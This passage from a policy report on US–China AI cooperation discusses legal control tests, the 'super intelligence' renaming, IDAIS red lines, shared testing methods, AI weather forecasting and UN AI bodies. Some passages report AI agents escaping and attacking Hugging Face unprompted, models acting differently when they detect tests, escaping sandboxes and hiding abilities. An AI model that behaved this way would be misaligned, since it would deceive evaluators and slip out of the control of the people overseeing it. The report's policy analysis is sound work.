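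Li's most practical suggestion is to apply to AI systems, by analogy, the two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls people who act for it. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by itself, the US government would probably not meet either test for control, and Beijing would have a legal reason to treat the intrusion as an accident, though it would still need evidence that the agent had acted by itself.

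### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He had already polled his social media followers about a new name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one poll.

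Four days later the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, though the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout. When reporters asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American choice of term and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The two governments would not need to seek consensus if they had already agreed, so the White House probably mistook Chinese politeness for agreement, or chose to present it that way.

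The new name is a problem because researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Walker could not establish whether Trump had this meaning in mind, but the administration uses the term for AI in general. For instance, the Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power has "American Super Intelligence Technology" in its title, although it deals with chips that companies use for today's models. Chinese has the same problem because the usual translation, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is also a common term for superhuman AI.

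Someone who reads "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense would conclude that the new channel excludes almost everything that has gone wrong so far, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. Conversely, an official used to the new terminology could mistake a scientist's call for governments to ban superintelligence, meaning systems that nobody has built, for a proposal to ban chatbots.

The danger is greater with promises about human control, because a government that promises to keep "SI" under human control could later try to escape the promise by arguing that its present systems are not superintelligent. Negotiators could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text cover the same systems. They would also need a separate English term for superhuman AI, since both governments may eventually want to discuss it.

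### Talks between scholars and scientists

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have concentrated on military AI. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for them, according to Brookings, and the teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to an interim report by Tsinghua CISS (2024). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's senior policy official under Biden, introduced the work at Brookings (2025). China Daily quotes him as saying that consistent teams had taken part through two US administrations. This continuity is probably the talks' greatest advantage over the official ones, which lapsed after a single round in 2024.

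The International Dialogues on AI Safety focus more on AI that escapes human control. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in 2023, and five meetings had taken place by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

| Meeting | What the participants produced |
|---|---|
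| Oxford, October 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety, including much more spending on research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proposals for emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A call for safety checks before release and for red lines that outsiders can verify |
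| London, 2026 | A declaration that addresses loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems |

The Beijing meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), is the most specific of these texts. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, signed it, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists agreed that no AI system should:

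- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

These lines are clear enough to discuss but not yet to enforce. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that repeatedly improve themselves. Whether such models cross the line on self-improvement depends on whether engineers must approve each change or can approve the whole process in advance. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but someone would have to decide whether the harm was "serious".

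The Venice meeting addressed enforcement. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants wanted countries to prepare for dangers from advanced AI that might emerge at any time. They also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, so that regulators would not have to prove a danger first. This is sensible because developers know their models best, but it requires a regulator with the power to reject weak evidence. Neither the United States nor China has given a regulator that power over frontier models generally.

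A wider campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urged governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, they had not reached one.

### From expert proposals to government promises

The clearest example of an expert proposal becoming a US–China commitment is the principle that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had publicly agreed on it by the spring of 2024, and Biden and Xi endorsed it that November.

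The order of events and Kahl's background suggest that the experts helped bring about the agreement, but do not prove it. The United States did not need persuading, since it had made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022. The talks may have had more influence in Beijing, where officials could see that Chinese scholars, some with military backgrounds, had accepted the principle without controversy. Neither government seems to have publicly credited the talks.

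Scientists' warnings about loss of control may have influenced Chinese technical advice. The Beijing statement of March 2024 covered AI that copies itself and seeks power, and TC260's first framework included both dangers six months later. Sheehan and Singer describe the framework's second version as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Xue Lan, who took part in the Venice meeting, had also advised the Chinese government. However, these ideas were common in AI research by 2024, so TC260's writers could have found them elsewhere. The framework is also only advice, so it is a much weaker result than a promise by two presidents.

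None of the five red lines has become a joint US–China commitment. They would restrict companies that both governments want to succeed, whereas the nuclear promise made in Lima restricted something that neither government planned to do. Experts who want another such agreement might do best to propose a promise that requires little change now but would be embarrassing to break later, such as never releasing a model that the government's own testers have found able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

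### Exchanging methods for testing models

Bessent endorsed exchanges on testing in his speech of 10 November, saying he expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He was speaking at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The exchange was an American hope, and no public account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later mentions it.

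Testing before release would complement the incident channel. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, points out that the channel only starts to work after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This is more ambitious than Bessent's proposal, under which officials could compare methods without requiring any company to use them.

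At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested starting with two technical problems, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and some get out of the isolated environments where developers test them. Engineers can look for the first problem by giving a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once in a realistic setting, and comparing its behaviour. Explaining this method to a rival laboratory would make that laboratory's results more reliable without helping anyone build a weapon.

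Other material is more sensitive.

| What one side might share | Benefit to the other side | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to tell whether a model has recognised a test | More reliable results | Very little |
| The result at which a model counts as dangerous | A common threshold | Which dangers the government fears most |
| Lessons about isolating agents | Fewer escapes | Weak points, if a laboratory describes its own systems in detail |
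| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | Tests that do not underestimate the danger | Ways to make a model more useful, including to attackers |
| Questions and correct answers about pathogens | Exact comparison of results | Laboratory steps for making a weapon |
| Software flaws found during tests | A chance to repair them | A means of attack until the repair |

The two governments could exchange most of the material in the first three rows now. They should not exchange the pathogen questions. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities are the hardest case. A test that omits them may pass a dangerous model, but a good method can also be used to get more out of the model.

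Testers can also compare results without revealing their questions. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each use secret questions to test the same 20 open-weight models for their ability to help with biological weapons. Each sends the other only a list of the models it considers dangerous. To prevent copying, they could first exchange cryptographic fingerprints of their lists, which would expose any later change. If each laboratory picked five models at random, the two lists would share only 1.25 models on average. If the lists share four, the laboratories are probably measuring much the same thing, and they can use their meeting to discuss the two models that appear on only one list.

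This works for models that anyone can download. It would reveal little about the most advanced American models before release, because their makers would not give them to a Chinese laboratory. Each government would have to rely on its own testers for those models, and China would have to take American results largely on trust.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable model at this stage because data was lacking and the two sides viewed the risks differently. He thought that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Comparing test results would provide some of the missing data, so it could prepare for firmer agreements even if Lewis is right that it is too early for them.

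### Authority, candour and leaks

One objection to unofficial talks is that the participants cannot commit anyone. At the same event, Kyle Chan stressed the need for official dialogue because it brings "buy-in from Beijing". Without approval from China's leadership, Chinese laboratories and ministries have little reason to act on what a professor agreed to in Munich. Supporters can reply that officials need someone to prepare the details, and that the nuclear principle was ready when Biden and Xi wanted it. Both points are right, and bringing technical experts into the official talks would address them.

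A second worry is that Chinese participants may only repeat the government's line. The glossary provides some evidence for this. On autonomous weapons, the Chinese working group largely reproduced Beijing's 2022 paper for the United Nations, including its very narrow category of "unacceptable" weapons. But the Chinese scholars offered their own definitions where no official one existed, as with loss of control and meaningful human control. The Americans also quoted their government's documents at length, though they had more freedom to criticise them. Private meetings may be franker than published texts, but outsiders cannot check. Foreign negotiators can still learn a good deal from a faithful account of Beijing's position, so long as they don't mistake it for independent opinion.

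Leaks are the most serious concern for exchanges on testing. The National University of Defense Technology, which employs two of the glossary's Chinese authors, has been on the US trade blacklist since 2015. US export rules generally do not cover published information, so publishing a definition causes no legal difficulty, but explaining an unpublished test method to these two authors could require a licence.

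The safest approach is to limit the exchanges to material that both sides are willing to publish. China Daily reports that Chan recommends "selective sharing", beginning with limited or already public information about incidents and adding more over time. This greatly reduces the danger of leaks but makes the early meetings less valuable, since engineers could read much of the material at home. The main benefit of these meetings would be the chance to ask questions. A Chinese engineer who has read about an American model's escape could ask which safeguard failed first, and an American could ask how a Chinese laboratory noticed that its model was hiding an ability.

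## AI for climate and other shared benefits

Several Chinese scholars would start with uses of AI that help both countries, such as forecasting floods, because fear of leaks would limit what experts can tell each other much less than it does when they discuss dangerous models. They argue that this work has little military value and that the public can see its results. They also hope that the people involved will later cooperate on harder subjects.

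### Who wants to start here

The most detailed proposal comes from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He doubts that the two governments will soon be open with each other about nuclear weapons, so he wants them to do as much as possible in less sensitive areas. He suggests pilot projects through the United Nations in climate monitoring, disaster management, farming, basic education and early warning of epidemics. He expects only "a modest improvement" in relations.

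In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) wrote more directly about moving from easy subjects to hard ones. Two weeks after the Geneva talks, they recommended starting with small pilots. They also suggested adding AI governance to existing talks on subjects such as climate and narcotics, and having the teams that work on different subjects meet, to prepare for further cooperation.

Other scholars at Tsinghua would start with different subjects. Xiao Qian thinks protecting children, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects. In *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all*, Sun and Sun (2024) favour training researchers from developing countries and sharing computing power with them. In CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translated essay from January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng suggest joint work against crime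 and terrorism.

Among Americans, Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, comes closest to Sun's position. *Beyond political cycles* (Peng and Zhang, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in October 2026 that Chinese and American experts still agree on much about climate change and that most green technology should not count as a security matter. The US government has not taken up the idea. The September agreement on an AI dialogue does not mention climate work, but it leaves room for it by covering "benefits" as well as risks.

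### Weather models: shared data and a common test

Traditional weather forecasting uses supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one set of conditions leads to the next. Training it requires a complete record, but observations have gaps, especially over the oceans. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, fills the gaps by combining old observations with a physics model. The resulting record, ERA5, gives hourly conditions for the whole world back to 1940, and anyone can download it.

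Chinese and American developers both train weather models on the ERA5 dataset. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FengWu was trained entirely on ERA5, according to Hugging Face's *FengWu*, and the Hong Kong Observatory uses the model in its forecasts. A model from the University of Washington and the chip company Nvidia was also trained on ERA5, according to ECMWF's *UWAtmosNVIDIA*.

ECMWF also runs a competition called the AI Weather Quest. Each week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. Forecasting this far ahead is difficult, but a good forecast gives people time to stock up on food or prepare to evacuate. ECMWF (2026) gives the example of a forecast that places a cyclone risk in north-west Madagascar, whereas a seasonal forecast could only narrow it to a broad region of the Indian Ocean.

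The teams give probabilities for five ranges, from lowest to highest, that past weather makes equally likely. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, report results as a ranked probability skill score, which compares each forecast with a baseline that always gives every range 20 percent. Its standard form is:

$$\text{RPSS}=1-\frac{\text{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{RPS}_{\text{baseline}}},\qquad \text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2$$

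Here *F<sub>k</sub>* is the total probability that the forecast gives to the lowest *k* ranges, and *O<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the actual weather fell in one of them and 0 if it did not. Suppose a week falls in the hottest range. The baseline has an RPS of 1.2. A forecast of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, from coldest to hottest, has an RPS of 0.765, which gives a skill score of about 0.36. The same forecast in reverse order would have a skill score of about −0.47. A skill score of zero means the forecast did only as well as the baseline.

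By March 2026, 42 teams had entered the competition, including 11 from the United States and 10 from China. Only seven beat the baseline in the winter of 2025–26, according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026). A team led by Microsoft came first, and a team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in eastern China came second in the three-week forecasts and third in the four-week forecasts. The University of Washington and Nvidia team also beat the baseline, and one of its ten members works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The following spring, a team from China's weather service and Fudan University was among the top scorers, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*.

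Microsoft's team used AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecast. Talib and colleagues found that the best model trained only on past data seldom beat ECMWF's forecast by a statistically significant margin, except on rainfall. AI forecasting therefore still depends on the observations and physics models that governments pay for.

### What a joint project would add

Scientists from both countries already use the same data, enter the same competition and sometimes join the same team, and they did not need an agreement between Washington and Beijing to do so. To be useful, a government project would have to provide something these scientists cannot get for themselves.

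China runs tens of thousands of automatic weather stations but shares readings from only a small fraction of them abroad. It could share more, which would improve everyone's forecasts, including its own, because weather crosses borders.

Another shared benefit is help for poorer countries. Limited computing power may keep some weather services out of the competition, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). Suppose China and the United States each gave Kenya's weather service a model and the computers to run it. Both models would forecast rainfall three weeks ahead in one river basin for two rainy seasons. Kenyan officials would decide beforehand to move food and medicine whenever the forecast chance of very heavy rain, normally 20 percent, rose above 40 percent. Afterwards they could count the useful warnings and the wasted journeys, and people in the basin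 would know whether supplies had arrived before any flood. Two seasons would be too short to prove much about the models.

Engineers would also practise skills that AI safety tests require. Teams in the AI Weather Quest forecast weather that has not happened yet, so they cannot cheat by memorising the answers. ECMWF also publishes its scoring scripts, so a team that doubts its result can check it. The University of Washington and Nvidia team still got the scoring categories wrong, and all its forecasts before 9 October 2025 were seriously in error. Two governments comparing tests of dangerous models could make a similar mistake and pass a model that should have failed. Forecasts can eventually be checked against the actual weather, but there is no equally safe way to find out whether a model would have helped a terrorist.

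In public health, the two countries have done joint work that neither could easily have done alone. In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers followed nearly 250,000 women in China and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Supporters of the two countries' science agreement credit it with reducing birth defects, among other benefits, according to News Central.

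### Methane leaks

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from coal mines, gas wells and landfills. It absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared sunlight, so satellites can detect leaks where those wavelengths are unusually weak. AI can search many satellite images for plumes and, with wind data, help estimate how much gas is escaping. China showed AI tools for monitoring emissions at COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI tools support emissions monitoring and climate resilience* (2026).

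A joint project on methane would produce results quickly, since an operator can often repair a leak within days. But it would be more sensitive than weather forecasting because satellite images also show whose mine or well is leaking. The UN Environment Programme sends governments and companies satellite alerts about large leaks, but it reported in 2024 that only about 1 percent of some 1,200 alerts had brought a response. This is a discouraging precedent for any warning system that does not require a reply, including the AI incident channel.

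US law also makes cooperation harder. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA, which runs many of the American satellites that observe the Earth, from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance.

### Obstacles in 2026

The Trump administration may be harder to persuade on climate than on any other shared benefit. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It sent no official delegation to COP31, ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026) reports. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors went anyway, encouraged by the Democrats' gains in that month's congressional elections, and promised a return to the Paris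 Agreement. They cannot keep that promise while Trump opposes it.

The September summit that produced the AI dialogue also brought the two countries closer on fossil fuels. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A joint forecasting project would be more likely to win support in Washington if its organisers presented it as protection against storms and crop failures.

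The rules on joint research also complicate projects that use AI to study the climate, because these fall only partly within the two governments' science and technology agreement. The governments renewed the agreement for five years in December 2024, after more than a year of negotiation. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) reports that it covers climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality, but excludes work on AI and semiconductors.

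The State Department said that the agreement does not support the "development" of critical technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. This wording may still allow some work with AI, because officials could argue that running an existing weather model does not develop AI, while training a better one does. But the governments had not published the text when AIP's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* appeared, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against either use. Sharing data from earthquake sensors, which an American official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) as an example of permitted work, is much safer. Some Republicans objected even to this narrower agreement.

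Weather data is also militarily sensitive, because armed forces need it to plan flights and missile launches. In October 2023 China's Ministry of State Security announced that it had found hundreds of foreign-linked weather stations illegally sending data abroad, some of them near military sites. Beijing might therefore refuse to share the observations that would be most useful to a joint project.

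Weather models account for very little of the electricity that AI uses, which weakens the objection that this kind of work consumes too much power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres as a whole had used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. It expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, with China and the United States responsible for nearly 80 percent of the growth. But the Jiangsu team's rainfall method runs in less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer, and the University of Washington and Nvidia team used no more than 64 specialised chips. Chip controls would not seriously hinder work on this scale.

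The two governments could address AI's electricity use more directly by agreeing on how data centres should measure and report it. That would be harder than working together on rainfall forecasts, because the figures would also reveal how much computing power each country has.

### Whether easy cooperation leads to hard cooperation

Sun and Zhang's plan assumes that cooperation on an easy subject helps with the next one, but the record of US–China science and climate agreements offers little support for this. According to SecurityWeek, the two countries signed their first science agreement in January 1979, when they opened diplomatic relations to counter the Soviet Union. SCMP's *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars* reports that government agencies later signed nearly 100 protocols under it. In that case, the governments first agreed on the hardest subject,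 a common enemy, and scientific cooperation followed.

The best example for Sun and Zhang's view is probably from November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets. The announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible, and ten months later the two leaders reached an agreement on cyber theft of trade secrets. Working together on climate may have helped, but Washington was also threatening sanctions over the thefts, and that threat explains the second agreement at least as well.

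Later events suggest that easy cooperation is hurt by bad relations more than it helps repair them. In 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis" if the rest of the relationship was a desert. A year later, Beijing suspended climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The talks later resumed, and a joint climate working group met in the week before the Geneva AI talks of May 2024, according to China Daily (2024). Neither series of official talks continued after Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi have since agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, which Sun and Zhang expected to be the harder subject, while Washington has withdrawn from climate diplomacy. If the two governments had moved their AI talks into the climate working group, as Sun and Zhang's suggestion would have allowed, the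 AI talks would probably have been harder to revive in 2026.

Better evidence that working contacts can last comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which began with a hard subject, AI-enabled weapons. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, although progress was halting. This suggests that keeping the same people meeting matters more than starting with an easy topic, but it is only one case, and the talks were unofficial.

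Joint forecasting would be worth doing for its own sake, because better warnings save lives. But it is a poor reason to postpone work on the AI incident channel, since officials can decide whom to call when an AI agent escapes without first working together on flood forecasts.

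## Proposals to work through the United Nations

China wants governments to write international rules on AI mainly at the United Nations. The United States has taken part in some of the UN's work on AI but refuses to give any world body control over the technology. The two countries were closer in 2024, when each supported an AI resolution the other had drafted.

### Who should write the rules

The main argument for working through the UN is that AI systems built in a few countries affect people everywhere, yet most governments have no say in how companies test or release them. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Earlier that month, he warned of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan,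 and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*).

Consent also helps with enforcement. If Washington and Beijing agreed that data centres must cut off any AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory, an agent running on rented computers in Brazil would still be out of reach unless Brazil had accepted the same rule. Brazil would probably be more willing to enforce a rule it had helped to write. However, the UN represents governments, many of which do not hold free elections, so a large majority in the General Assembly does not prove that the public in those countries agrees.

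The United States argues that a UN body would be slow, open to authoritarian influence and short of technical skill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". It also quotes a complaint in Trump's AI Action Plan that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

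The United States was reluctant to negotiate AI rules at the UN even before Trump returned to office. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Biden's officials did not say directly whether they would support doing so, and they seemed to avoid words like "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs.

The UN's record on the internet supports some of the American case. Geopolitechs, which still considers the UN the preferred place for AI rules, complained in 2024 that the UN had not produced a treaty on cybersecurity or data governance in the internet's 55 years. The General Assembly did adopt a convention on cybercrime that December, five years after deciding to negotiate one. Russia had proposed it, and human rights groups and technology companies warned that its rules on sharing evidence could help repressive governments pursue their critics.

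The complaint that the UN lacks technical skill is partly right. The UN can recruit excellent scientists, but unlike the American and British governments, it has no laboratory that tests frontier models. If the concern is authoritarian influence, staying away is a poor remedy, because China and Russia have more influence over a UN body when American officials are not there to argue with them.

### The two resolutions of 2024

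The General Assembly adopted the US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI on 21 March 2024, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution encourages governments and developers to find and reduce risks before they release a system, and to let users and outside researchers report flaws and incidents afterwards. It also calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

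The China-led resolution followed on 1 July 2024. It asks richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills, computing infrastructure and knowledge to use and develop AI. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, wording that Beijing can cite when it objects to American export controls.

The two texts have different priorities but do not contradict each other. The American text also mentions the gap between rich and poor countries, and the Chinese text also mentions safety. Both leave out military AI.

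Supporting the two General Assembly resolutions committed neither government to much. Both are recommendations, and the Assembly adopted them without a vote. China accepted in principle that human rights law applies to AI, but its regulators still require chatbots to avoid banned political topics. Five months after accepting in principle that AI companies should not face discrimination, the United States added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

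The resolutions are still useful to negotiators because they contain language that both governments have accepted. An American diplomat who wants China to report AI incidents can point to a text that China co-sponsored.

### How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue work

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. They took another eleven months to agree on the details, which the UN General Assembly set out in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

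The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so Chinese and American citizens can hold at most four seats, although their countries build most frontier models. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates.

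The Panel's job is to review existing research and publish one summary report a year. It may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe what a safety measure achieves but can't tell governments to adopt it. The resolution gives it no power to test models or demand information from companies, so it will not know about incidents that laboratories keep secret.

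The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It doesn't negotiate treaties. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Governments may then decide whether to continue either body when they review the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

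Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, and the Assembly votes separately on autonomous weapons. This probably made agreement easier, but if an AI agent escaped from a military laboratory and shut down civilian hospitals, a government could argue that the Dialogue had no mandate to discuss it.

### How China and the United States voted

| Decision | Result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
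| Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Co-sponsored it | Led it |
| Resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Led it | Supported it |
| Rules for the Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| Appointment of the Panel's members, February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | For | Against |

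UN General Assembly records confirm that the August 2025 resolution passed without a vote, so neither country voted against creating the two bodies. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to oppose it. The United States could easily have objected to the creation of the two bodies as well.

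American policy hardened soon afterwards. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and the United States was the only country to push back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reports.

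The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry that a body created to study AI will lead to one that controls it.

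Ukraine abstained, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but a scientist who depends on an authoritarian government may not feel free to contradict it. Britain's representative asked the Panel to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Readers could then judge whether one member had been able to weaken a finding.

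China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Doing so could leave the Panel less time for dangerous capabilities.

### The Panel's first report and the Geneva session

The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) announcement, the report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights, security and the environment. The Panel also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The first full report is due in 2027.

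The Panel's co-chairs used stronger language in the announcement. Yoshua Bengio pointed to growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively and said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said that the risks "to our species" were too high on the present course.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a late-July discussion among experts, some of whom saw growing agreement about AI risks. They noted that the Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* cover many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biosecurity and lost jobs. Bengio leads both projects, so this overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Brookings also lists an article in which Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argue that the Preliminary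 Report does not establish the Panel's independence.

The 40 experts wrote the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That pace is some evidence against the complaint that the UN is too slow. Most of the delay came earlier, while governments negotiated the Panel's rules and chose its members.

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

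In the session on the gap between rich and poor countries, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the main channel and for a focus on capacity building. He also said that "digital sovereignty" gives each country the right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). In practice, this right would protect a country that bought Chinese AI from American pressure to stop.

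The United States took part too, despite its vote in February. Nextgov reports that, a month before the session, Helberg saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure, but that his government had not yet decided how to do so. The United States could discuss all three in Geneva without accepting anyone's authority over American companies.

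The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence among the governments in Geneva, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The list does not include loss of control, the Panel's gravest warning. According to Brookings, governments ranked capacity building first in consultations for the Dialogue, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first.

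The UN may struggle to restrain frontier AI because most of its members build no frontier models and have more pressing needs, such as electricity, computers and trained staff. When every state has a voice, the agenda reflects those needs. That is fair, but it may not lead to rules for the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa (Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was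 signed*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO is not part of the UN. Its founding agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026)). Its aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical AI (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but this did not give it UN status.

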